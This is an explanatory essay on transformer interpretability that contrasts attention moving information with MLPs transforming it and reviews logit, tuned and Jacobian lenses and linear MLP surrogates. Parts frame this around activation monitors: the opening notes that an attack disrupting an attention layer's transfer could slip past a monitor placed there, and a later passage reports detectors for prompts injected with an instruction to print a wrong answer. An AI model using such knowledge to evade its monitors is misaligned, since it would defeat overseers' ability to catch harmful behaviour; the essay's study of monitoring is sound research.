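# How much of a transformer's computation moves information, how much transforms it, and what this means for oversight

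## What it means to move information and to transform it

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that might come next. Between input and output, it alternates two kinds of layers. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another's, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. As a rough guide, attention moves information and MLPs do the computing. But how much of a model's behavior comes from moving existing information rather than computing something new depends heavily on how one defines "moving" and "new".

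The difference between moving and transforming information matters when overseers choose where to monitor a model for dangerous behavior. A monitor can read the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and raise an alarm when they indicate that a request is harmful. Suppose that an MLP in layer 12 detects a harmful request, and a later attention layer carries this result to the position where the model begins its reply. Switching off either component may prevent the refusal. But a monitor on the attention layer receives only what that layer picked up, so an attack that disrupted the transfer and left the detection intact would get past this monitor but not one that reads the MLP.

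### Token vectors, heads and the readout

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of d numbers. In GPT-2 Medium, a small open model from OpenAI, d is 1,024. Each position then has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every attention and MLP layer adds its output, called the layer's update. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them erases it by adding the negative.

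An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. The layer changes it as follows:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aₕ(i, j) Wₕ xⱼ

Here h runs over the heads and j over position i and all positions before it. The weights Aₕ(i, j) form the head's attention pattern and determine how much position i reads from each position j. They are never negative and add up to 1 for each i. The matrix Wₕ is the value-output map, often called the OV circuit. The head applies this linear map to what it reads before writing the result at position i. The map passes on only a small part of the vector, often 64 or 128 dimensions.

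The MLP's update involves no position but i:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + W₂ σ(W₁xᵢ + b₁) + b₂

W₁ usually maps the vector to 4d numbers, one for each neuron. The activation function σ then acts on each number separately, and W₂ maps the result back to d numbers. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth function. Without σ, the two matrices would multiply into one, and the MLP would reduce to that matrix and an offset.

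After the last layer, an unembedding matrix U turns the residual stream into logits, Uxᵢ, one score for each candidate next token. A softmax (exponentiate, then divide by the total) turns these scores into probabilities. Because the final xᵢ is the original token vector plus all the updates, each logit is approximately a sum with one term per component. The sum is not exact because real models also rescale the vector before each layer and before U, which is called layer normalization, and the scale depends on the whole vector. Architectures also differ. For example, the Pythia models, an open family used in many of these experiments, compute attention and MLP side by side from the same input.

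### Choosing where to attend

If we record every attention pattern when a model runs and reuse those patterns on a second run, each head becomes a linear map, so scaling or adding its inputs scales or adds its outputs in the same way. Elhage and colleagues point out that in a model with only attention layers, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. Fixing the attention patterns does not make MLPs linear, because their activation function is nonlinear.

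Computing the attention patterns is not linear. A head scores each pair of positions by xᵢᵀQₕxⱼ, where Qₕ is its query-key map, and passes the scores through a softmax. The score multiplies one position's vector by another's, and the softmax makes each position's weight depend on the other positions' scores. In *Some intuitions about transformers*, Arora says a head must first work out where information needs to move from and to, and then move it. Freezing the pattern makes only the second step linear.

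Sometimes nearly all the difficulty in moving information lies in finding what to copy. An ordinary induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token after it, and copies that token. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that matches rhyming words instead of identical tokens. From "gleam" it attends back to the line break after "dream". The query-key map matches the vowel sound at the end of one line with a line break that followed the same sound earlier, and the value-output map copies that line break, as it would in an ordinary induction head.

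A second head in the same model picks out the odd one in a list. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that name five cities and say they are all in one country, when one is not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. In the residual stream, a country's vector points slightly toward those of its own cities (a mean cosine similarity of 0.17, where 1 means the same direction). After the head's query and key projections, the similarity is −0.47 for the country's own cities and about zero for cities elsewhere, which favors the foreign city. An analysis that freezes the attention pattern would show that information about the foreign city reached the country's position, but would leave out the comparison that selected it. The head's behavior is messier on ordinary text, and Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only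 part of what it does with places.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, go further and argue that for many prompts the reason a head attended where it did is the crux of the computation. Line breaking in fixed-width text may be an example. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters so far in a line on curved surfaces. They also found that attention heads "twist" these surfaces to estimate how far away the end of the line is, which means that heads take part in arithmetic.

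### A worked example

Two positions and two features are enough to show both kinds of work. Position A holds (1, 0) and position B holds (0, 1). One might read the first number as "asks for instructions" and the second as "mentions explosives". A head at B puts weight 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, and its value-output map changes nothing, so its update is (0.9, 0.1). B now holds (0.9, 1.1). An MLP neuron at B then computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and outputs 1.0. With the attention weights held fixed, the four possible cases come out like this:

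| Features present | B after the head | x₁ + x₂ | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | (0.9, 1.1) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Only B's | (0, 1.1) | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Only A's | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 | 0 |
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The neuron computes an approximate AND. No matrix and offset could produce its column of outputs. For any such map, the outputs for "both" and "neither" must have the same sum as the outputs for the two single-feature cases, and here the sums are 1.0 and 0.1. The head doesn't compute anything like this, but it supplies one of the two features the neuron combines.

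The standard experimental tools are easy to try on this model. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with an uninformative value such as its average over many texts, to see what changes. Ablating the head leaves B at (0, 1) and the neuron at 0. Ablating the neuron also leaves 0, so by this measure each accounts for the entire output. Patching means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from a run on another prompt. When only B's feature is present, the output is 0.1. Inserting the head's update from the run when both features are present raises the output to 1.0, so the difference between the two prompts lies in what the head carried.

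A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to detect a property. Researchers usually score probes by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At B, before the head has acted, a probe for A's feature can do no better than 0.5, because B's vector is the same whether or not A's feature is there. After the head has acted, but before the neuron has computed anything, a probe that adds the two numbers and uses a threshold of 1.5 detects the AND perfectly. A successful probe therefore shows that a property is readable at some point in the model, but not that the model has computed it there or uses it.

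The common metric for whole models is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

### Three tests of routing

Routing means carrying information that is already present to another position or a later layer. Researchers use at least three tests for it, often without saying which. A component passes the position test if it brings information from one position to another. It passes the linearity test if its output is a linear function of its input when any attention pattern is held fixed. It passes the readability test if a linear reader could already have got everything it adds from its inputs.

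The readability test has to mention a reader because "adds information" would be useless as a criterion. By the data processing inequality, a classical theorem, processing a signal cannot increase the information it holds about anything else. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) therefore concludes that the internal vectors of BERT, an early language model from Google, contain exactly the same information about any task as the original sentence. Yet the vectors are far more useful than the sentence to models that take them as input.

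Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, resolve the paradox by limiting who does the reading. Fix a family V of allowed predictors. The usable information that X holds about Y is then

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (negative log probability) that any predictor in V can reach when given X, and H(Y) is the same without X. If V contains every conceivable predictor, this is Shannon's ordinary measure and processing can never raise it. If V is smaller, processing can. Their example is an encrypted message. It determines its plain text completely, yet a reader who cannot break the code learns next to nothing until someone decrypts it. When V contains only linear predictors with Gaussian noise of a fixed size, usable information reduces to the variance that a linear regression explains. This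 is the version that matters for transformers, and it gives transformation a definite meaning: computing a feature that no fixed linear map could have read from the inputs.

The three tests agree on the toy model. The head works across positions, is linear, and adds nothing that a linear reader of A and B together could not already get. The neuron works only at B, is nonlinear, and produces a value that no linear map could. However, the probe with its line at 1.5 could already sort the cases, because a cutoff is itself a small nonlinearity and is enough for an AND. If the neurons had computed an exclusive or ("one feature but not both"), no single cutoff would have been enough.

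### Heads that change what they carry

The tests give different answers for heads whose value-output map turns one concept into another. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, multiplied each head's value-output map by the token embeddings on one side and the unembedding on the other. For every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, this gives a score for how strongly the head promotes the second token when it reads the first. Some heads copy, so that "France" promotes "France", while in others "France" promotes "Paris". In Pythia 12B, Elhelo and Geva switched off the heads that scored highest on countries and capitals, up to 150 heads, and accuracy on prompts such as "The capital of France is" fell from 0.97 to 0.00. Removing equally many random heads left it at 0.95. Accuracy on control tasks, which call for other relations, hardly changed.

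Such a head counts as routing on two of the tests, because it moves information across positions when it reads the country from a later position, and its value-output map is linear. Yet it produces "Paris", which the prompt never mentions. The result of the readability test depends on which readers are allowed. If any linear map is allowed, the capital was already readable before the head acted, since the head's own value-output map followed by the unembedding is such a map. If only the model's own unembedding is allowed, "Paris" became readable when the head acted. On the strict definition of transformation the head routes, but someone looking for where the model stores its knowledge of capitals would want to look in the head's value-output matrices.

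The fall to 0.00 is consistent with both descriptions, because removing heads that merely carried "France" to a later MLP would cause the same fall. Better evidence that these heads supply the capital comes from their weights, checked against live activations. In Meta's Llama-3.1 8B, the score that Elhelo and Geva computed from the weights for this relation correlates at 0.85 with what the heads write when the model runs.

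*Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "first" into "second", in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. These heads increment with a linear value-output map, but the map acts on vectors that the model's first MLP has already transformed. In that MLP's output, Gould and colleagues found features that mark a number's last digit, and the same feature is present for "2", "32", "February" and "second". "Tuesday" therefore depends on both the MLP, which prepares a common code for position in a sequence, and the head, which shifts that code by one.

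A successor head doesn't have to move anything between positions either. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports a search for successor heads in three models of the one-billion-parameter class. In OLMo and OLMoE, the leading candidates put at least 78% of their attention on their own position. Pythia 1B's leading candidate put 91% on the previous token. The search selected heads by their attention patterns, which cannot by themselves show that these heads do the incrementing. But a head that increments while attending to its own position would fail the position test and pass the linearity test.

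*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) lists another kind of value-output map, found in copy suppression heads, which lower the logit of the token they attend to. The query-key map can also control whether a conversion happens. Kamath and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit", a limited set of heads links features for "small" to features for "large". Weakening the features for "opposite" on the query side made the model offer synonyms of "petit" instead. Whether the conversion happened therefore depended on a nonlinear computation, even though the conversion itself may well be linear.

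The two tests also disagree about MLPs, but in the opposite direction. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLPs with linear surrogates, each a fixed matrix and offset fitted to imitate the original. This raised perplexity by just 0.38% in layer 5 of GPT-2 Large, but by 513% in layer 0 of Pythia-2.8B. By the position test, neither MLP routes, because neither has access to other positions. By the linearity test, the Pythia layer is far from routing, but the GPT-2 layer comes close, at least on average. A small average increase in perplexity can hide a few tokens for which the nonlinearity is essential.

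### Why counting does not settle it

The MLPs' share of a model's parameters or operations doesn't establish how much of what the model does is transformation. An MLP of the usual width has 8d² + 5d parameters, while the query, key, value and output matrices of an attention layer have about 4d², so MLPs hold about two-thirds of a layer's parameters. Arora puts their share of all operations at 80% for OPT-175B, a large open model that Meta released in 2022.

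However, parameters measure capacity, and a layer may use little of it. Every MLP in GPT-2 Large has about 13.1 million parameters, but Balogh's surrogate for the one in layer 5 has 1.6 million. Shares of arithmetic depend on prompt length, because computing attention patterns takes more arithmetic per token as the number of earlier tokens grows, while an MLP uses the same amount for each token. A longer prompt therefore changes the ratio even if the model does the same thing with it. Both counts also miss how components depend on each other. In the toy model, the head delivers a single useful number, and the model can't compute the AND without it.

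A deeper objection to counting by module is that the boundary between modules is partly a convention. *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) proves that an MLP neuron can be rewritten as an attention head with an internal dimension of 1. The construction adds one constant "bias token" to the text and lets each position attend only to itself and to that token. The head gives the position itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −z, where z is the neuron's input, so the softmax puts a weight of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) on the position itself. The head reads the value z from that position and 0 from the bias token, so its output is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is exactly the SiLU activation function.

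The proof covers SiLU and rescaled versions of it, which approximate GELU to within about 0.02 and ReLU as closely as desired. The toy neuron could therefore be converted into an attention head, whose attention pattern would compute the AND. To use this method, GPT-2 Medium would need 4,096 more heads in every layer, on top of the 16 it has. Huben and Morris can also build the unusual attention mask into the weights, but the model then trains poorly. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such heads.

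The proof does rule out inferring a component's role from its name. A component is a mover if its causal role in a behavior is to carry existing information, and a transforming component if that role is to compute a new feature. An attention head or an MLP could in principle be either, and the same component may play different roles in different behaviors.

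## Reading a prediction out of every layer

If a model's later layers only carried an answer that earlier layers had worked out, one could read the answer from the middle of the model. The simplest tool for this is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. It applies the model's last step, the unembedding, to the residual stream at every layer. This shows when an answer becomes readable, which is a poor guide to when the model has finished computing it.

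### The logit lens

Write xₗ for the residual stream at one position after layer l, Norm for the model's final layer normalization and U for its unembedding matrix. To use the lens, run the model on a text, save xₗ and compute

LogitLens(xₗ) = U · Norm(xₗ)

A softmax then gives next-token probabilities, as it does at the end of the model. The model's actual logits are U · Norm(xₗ + the updates of all later layers), so the lens does the same calculation with every later update set to zero.

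nostalgebraist tried this on the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers. The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Then came words of roughly the right kind, and then better guesses, which often came close to the final prediction long before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later layers changed to "oregressive". On this view, the residual stream holds a running guess about the next token and each layer improves it a little. Researchers call this iterative refinement, or iterative inference.

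One of the post's own examples doesn't fit this picture well. The first sentence of the text contained the phrase "when people say plasma", and the second broke off after "when people say", so the model only had to copy "plasma" from the first. Yet "plasma" reached the top of the list only in the very last layers. Copying a token is almost purely routing, so an answer that appears late need not come from a late transformation. We also can't tell from the lens whether the word arrived late, or arrived earlier in a form that U doesn't decode.

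The method relies on middle layers using roughly the same coordinates as the last layer. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, which makes shared coordinates more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the lens fails on several open models: the GPT-Neo family, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top guess was often the token the model had just processed rather than a plausible next token.

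nostalgebraist had already run into trouble with GPT-Neo in a 2021 notebook, which extended the lens to other models and to the separate contributions of attention and MLPs within each layer. The notebook's remedy was to keep the model's last layer and skip only the layers in between. Belrose and colleagues found that this only partly worked.

Even when the logit lens gives sensible words, it systematically favors some of them. Belrose and colleagues measured this bias by averaging the lens's predictions over many texts and comparing the result with the average of the model's final predictions. They used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average extra surprise from predicting with one distribution when the other is correct. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits.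 With a bias this large, a word whose probability rises from layer to layer may do so regardless of the text.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both problems with a matrix Tₗ and an offset cₗ for each layer:

TunedLens(xₗ) = U · Norm(Tₗxₗ + cₗ)

The offset makes up for what later layers add on average, and the matrix translates from the coordinates of layer l to those of the last layer. Together they form the layer's translator. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the translator, to minimize the average over many texts of

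KL(p ‖ qₗ) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / qₗ(v))

where p is the model's final distribution, qₗ is the lens's distribution at layer l, and v runs over the vocabulary. The target is the model's own output and not the true next token, so the translator has no incentive to learn things about the text that the model never uses. Each translator starts out as the plain logit lens and trains for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens. It is a drastic kind of linear replacement, since one matrix and one offset stand in for all the remaining layers.

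Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM, OPT, Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens's perplexity tended to fall smoothly with depth and was well below the logit lens's in every family. On a sample text, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while the tuned lens gave plausible words much earlier. Translators also still work fairly well after the model is fine-tuned. A set trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model built from it, with at most 0.3 bits per byte of extra divergence from Vicuna's output.

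Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model itself uses the features that the lens relies on. They searched for the direction in the residual stream whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They removed a direction by setting the vector's component along it to its average value. They then removed each direction from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. This shows that the lens doesn't rely on features the model ignores, though the model may still combine those features differently from the translator.

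### Do layers refine a prediction?

Falling perplexity across layers is weak evidence for iterative refinement, because later features should predict the output better than earlier ones in any working layered network, whether or not it keeps a running guess. If the network did keep such a guess in a common format, a translator trained for one layer should also work on others.

Belrose and colleagues tested this on Pythia 12B. They defined the transfer penalty as the rise in cross-entropy loss (average surprise at the correct token) when a translator trained for one layer is applied to another. Penalties were low between neighboring layers and tended to grow with distance. They also depended on direction. Two dimensions with unusually large values appear early in the model, and translators trained on layers after that point did worse on the layers before it than translators trained before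 it did on the layers after. So the format is similar from one layer to the next but drifts over the depth of the model.

A second test compares the direction of each update with the loss gradient. To first order, adding an update Δ to the residual stream changes the loss by the dot product of Δ with the gradient, so an update that improves the prediction should point against the gradient. In Pythia 6.9B, updates did so at least 95% of the time at every layer, though the cosine similarity between update and gradient never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. That is far more than chance would give in a space with millions of dimensions, but it means that over 99% of an update's squared length lies in directions that don't change the loss to first order. That part of the update could be material for later layers to work on.

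If refinement happens, attention and MLPs may contribute to it at different depths. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) tentatively divides a model into four stages, with a shift from attention-heavy to MLP-heavy computation before the third. In the third stage, the model strengthens relevant predictions and suppresses others, and in the fourth it turns them into a specific next token. If this is right, much of what a lens shows in late layers is MLPs adjusting the scores of existing candidates.

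### Splitting a logit into contributions

Because the final residual stream is a sum, we can also ask how much each component added to a token's logit. Suppose we hold the normalization's scale s at its value from the actual run. The logit of token t is then

logit(t) = uₜ·x₀/s + Σₖ uₜ·Δₖ/s

where uₜ is the row of U for that token, x₀ is the starting vector, and Δₖ is the update from component k. This is direct logit attribution. It is exact once s is fixed and the normalization's own weights are folded into U.

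In a small example, s = 1 and each vector has three numbers. The first is the logit of "Paris", the second is the logit of "London", and the third has zero weight in U. An MLP in layer 5 computes that the answer is Paris and writes this to the third number. A head in layer 20 then adds 1.5 times the third number to the first and 0.2 times it to the second.

| Component | Update | "Paris" | "London" | Gap |
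|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0.5, 0.7, 0) | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| MLP, layer 5 | (0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, layer 20 | (3.0, 0.4, 0) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MLP, layer 23 | (−0.9, −0.1, 0) | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | (2.6, 1.0, 2) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Direct logit attribution credits the head with 2.6, which is 163% of the gap of 1.6. Shares above 100% are common with this method because other terms are negative. The MLP in layer 5 gets no credit, although it produced the information that the head moved. If we remove this MLP and leave the last MLP's update as it is, the head has nothing to read, the gap drops from 1.6 to −1.0, and the answer becomes "London". Direct logit attribution counts only what a component writes in the direction that U reads, so it credits the last component to write the answer. Here that was a head that moves information, but in another model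 it could just as well be an MLP that converts a word an earlier head fetched.

Negative terms also occur in real models. An example in the Tuned Lens software's documentation tracks how each layer shifts the balance between a right and a wrong answer. Most of the support for the right answer comes from layers 8 to 11, but the MLP in layer 11 lowers the model's confidence in it. This MLP may keep the model from being overconfident, in which case its negative share would be part of the model working properly.

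### Readable before the model has finished

In the toy model, the two lenses would first show the answer at different layers. After layer 5, the residual stream is (0.5, 0.7, 2), and the logit lens puts "London" first. A tuned lens could learn to read the third number and would then show "Paris" at that layer. It could do so even if the third number only meant "France" and the model didn't produce "Paris" until layer 20, where a head would turn "France" into "Paris" as the capital heads that Elhelo and Geva studied do. This is possible because a linear translator can learn any step that a later layer performs linearly, and can also use correlations with what nonlinear layers will compute.

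This happens in practice. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared both lenses on Anthropic's Claude models with a new one, the Jacobian lens. It replaces the translator with an average derivative:

Jₗ = E[∂x_final(j) / ∂xₗ(i)], with j ≥ i

JacobianLens(xₗ) = U · Norm(Jₗxₗ)

The derivative measures how a tiny change in the residual stream at position i and layer l changes the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which Jₗ is the identity matrix.

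*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic commissioned, explains why a derivative and a fitted translator give different readings. A fitted translator learns what a layer's contents usually lead to by the last layer, including results that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative describes the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

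One test prompt required the model to identify Mars before answering "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as it moved up the layers. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model onward, and "Mars" appeared only lower on its list. Across six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found the most of these steps and the tuned lens found the fewest. However, the tuned lens was best at predicting the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. A lens can therefore score well on the tuned lens's training objective by hiding the steps that lead to the answer.

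These intermediates affect the model's answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues swapped the model's "spider" direction for its "ant" direction and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. They also worked at earlier layers than swaps of the answer itself, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This makes it unlikely that the answer was already finished at those earlier layers and later layers merely carried it forward.

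The evidence on this last point is less clear in other models. The review replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, but for some prompts swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate. According to the review, the Jacobian lens is also likely to miss concepts and produce false positives, partly because it has a direction only for single-token concepts.

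The tuned lens's output in early layers may depend even less on the prompt. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in the first third of Claude's layers, the tuned lens's whole advantage over the logit lens came from the offset cₗ, which is the same for every input. This may explain why *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that common words dominated the tuned lens's top guesses in early layers but were a minority of the logit lens's. If training made the offset favor frequent words, the tuned lens would show this pattern even if the model had made no prediction.

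The choice of lens doesn't always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) scores models on a pair of answer labels, and replacing its logit lens with tuned lenses made no significant difference in an exploratory check on 100 prompts. Comparing only two labels leaves fewer ways for a lens to distort the result.

Sometimes later layers even discard a correct answer. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models a few worked examples with wrong labels, followed by a question. When they used the tuned lens to read a prediction from each layer, accuracy peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the last. Anyone who read the prediction at the peak and assumed that the remaining layers only passed it along would often have been wrong about the model's output.

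The layer at which a model's top guess stops changing is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) tested five models from the Llama, Vicuna and Mistral families. Wrong answers nearly always settled later on average, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3. In Pythia 12B, the top guess also tended to settle later for questions that the model had taken longer to learn in training, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.66 on 11 tasks.

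### Readable without being used

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational rather than causal, and *PatchLens* (2026) notes that a model may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found clear cases of both problems.

In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish and then did one of four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continuing the passage, or spotting a sentence in another language. The word "Spanish" was about equally readable through the lens in all four. Replacing the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed the answers to the first two kinds on nearly every trial, for example from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish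 and noticed an inserted French sentence. A word can therefore be readable in a layer even when the behavior doesn't depend on that reading, and this caution also applies to refusal scores based on reading a word such as "sorry" from a middle layer.

The opposite case involves line-length counts. Gurnee and colleagues had shown earlier that Claude 3.5 Haiku stores these counts on curved surfaces. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage of fixed-width text, the Jacobian lens showed no numbers, and swapping the number directions didn't move the line break. The model still broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have represented the count in some form that the lens doesn't read. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The model used the count both times, but the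 lens could read it only when the model had to report it.

Some kinds of monitoring may not require turning activations into words. Belrose and colleagues ran Pythia 12B on nine tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a wrong answer. They trained outlier detectors on how the tuned lens's scores for each answer changed from layer to layer on normal prompts. The better detector reached an AUC of 1.00 on five tasks, but only 0.64 on a set of science questions. A simpler method, which measures how unusual the residual stream is at a single middle layer, matched it on those five tasks and reached 0.75 on the science questions. The simpler method did worse on only one task, a set of harder science questions, where it reached 0.57 and the tuned lens detector reached 0.81.

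## Replacing MLPs and whole layers with linear maps

The tuned lens replaces all of a model's remaining layers with one matrix and one offset, but only to read out a prediction. A harder test replaces part of the running model with a linear map and measures how much worse the model predicts text. If the model predicts equally well with a fixed matrix in place of an MLP, the MLP computed nothing that a linear map couldn't have computed from the same input. This is the linearity test for routing, and its results depend heavily on which parts are replaced and how many are replaced at once.

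### Why successive layers look almost linear

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, measured how well a linear map predicts the residual stream after a layer from the residual stream before it. (A layer here means an attention layer together with its MLP.) Put the vectors of many tokens before the layer into the rows of a matrix X, and the vectors after it into the rows of Y. Subtract the average row from each matrix, and divide each by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The linearity score is then

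score = 1 − min over A of ‖X̃A − Ỹ‖²

where A can be any d × d matrix. Because Ỹ has norm 1, the score is the share of the variance in Y that the best linear map explains. It came out at about 0.99 in the GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM families, among others.

Much of this score comes from the residual stream itself, because each layer's output contains a full copy of its input, which the identity matrix predicts perfectly. Suppose the residual stream has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The new length is √101, about 10.05, so the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is 10/10.05 = 0.995, regardless of how the update was computed. If no linear map can predict anything about the update, the best map is the identity, which misses only the update and scores 1 − 1/101 = 0.990. A layer whose own contribution is entirely nonlinear could therefore still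 score 0.99, or 0.917 if its update had length 3.

Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed the problem. They found that each layer's update is small compared with the residual stream, and that linearity fell significantly when they scored only the update, which is the layer's output minus its input. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) also includes a score without the residual part, for models that process images as well as text.

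Neighboring layers can become more similar while their updates become less linear. Razzhigaev and colleagues found this when they trained two small models with a penalty that pulled the vectors of neighboring layers toward the same direction. The penalty also raised the larger model's average score on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, from 43.3 to 46.1. Fine-tuning, by contrast, made the updates more linear in all seven models and on all four tasks they tried, by between 0.004 and 0.38.

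*Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses "linearity" to mean how straight a token's path through the layers is. It scales every layer's step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance between start and end, so a straight path scores 1. A path can be straight even if a nonlinear computation determined its direction. The paper's finding that linearity emerges with training therefore doesn't conflict with Razzhigaev and colleagues' finding that the linearity score with the residual part included falls during pretraining.

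### Fitting a matrix to a single MLP

A better test leaves the residual stream alone and imitates only the MLP's update. Balogh fits the linear surrogates for this by ridge regression. Run the model on 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and record the MLP's input xᵢ (after layer normalization) and its update yᵢ at each position. Then choose the matrix W and offset b that minimize

Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ + b − yᵢ‖² + λ‖W‖², with λ = 0.01

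The second term keeps W from growing very large in directions where the inputs hardly vary. The solution needs no gradual training. If the rows of X and Y hold the inputs and updates with their averages subtracted,

W = YᵀX(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ and b = ȳ − Wx̄

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Balogh put the surrogate in place of one MLP at a time and measured perplexity on other text, in six models from 162 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Layers count from 0.

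| Model | Layers tested | Cheapest layer | Most expensive layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 23 of 24 | 8: +1.6% | 23: +12.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | all 36 | 5: +0.38% | 31: +3.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 of 12 | 5: +8.6% | 2: +117.9% |
| Pythia-410M | 6 of 24 | 12: +3.1% | 6: +28.6% |
| Pythia-1B | 6 of 16 | 6: +7.4% | 2: +31.7% |
| Pythia-2.8B | all 32 | 10: +1.9% | 0: +513.2% |

Balogh concludes that every model has middle layers where the replacement degrades performance by less than 4%, but the table doesn't support this for Pythia-160M or Pythia-1B. Model size doesn't fully explain the differences. The median degradation falls as the Pythia models get larger, but the degradation at layer 0 rises from 27% at 1 billion parameters to 513% at 2.8 billion. In GPT-2 Large, it is 1.8% at layer 0. Balogh suggests that the order of operations is the likely explanation. In GPT-2, the MLP receives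 attention's output, while in Pythia the two run in parallel, so the MLP may have to do more on its own.

Perplexity measures how much the replacement damages the model's predictions. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, instead measured how closely a linear map can match an MLP, using the share of variance in the MLP's update that the best linear map explains on held-out text. In the smallest GPT-2, this share is 0.996 in layer 2 and 0.22 in layer 8. In Pythia-160M, it ranges from 0.45 in layer 1 to 0.99 in the last layer. The pattern across layers hardly changed when Whipp replaced the Wikipedia text with *Moby-Dick* or a book of mathematical puzzles (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99).

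Whipp argues that linearity is "learned, not architectural", because the two models have the same width, depth and activation function but very different profiles. This rules out those three features as the explanation, but the cause could still be architectural. The models also differ in the order of attention and MLP, which Balogh suspects is the cause.

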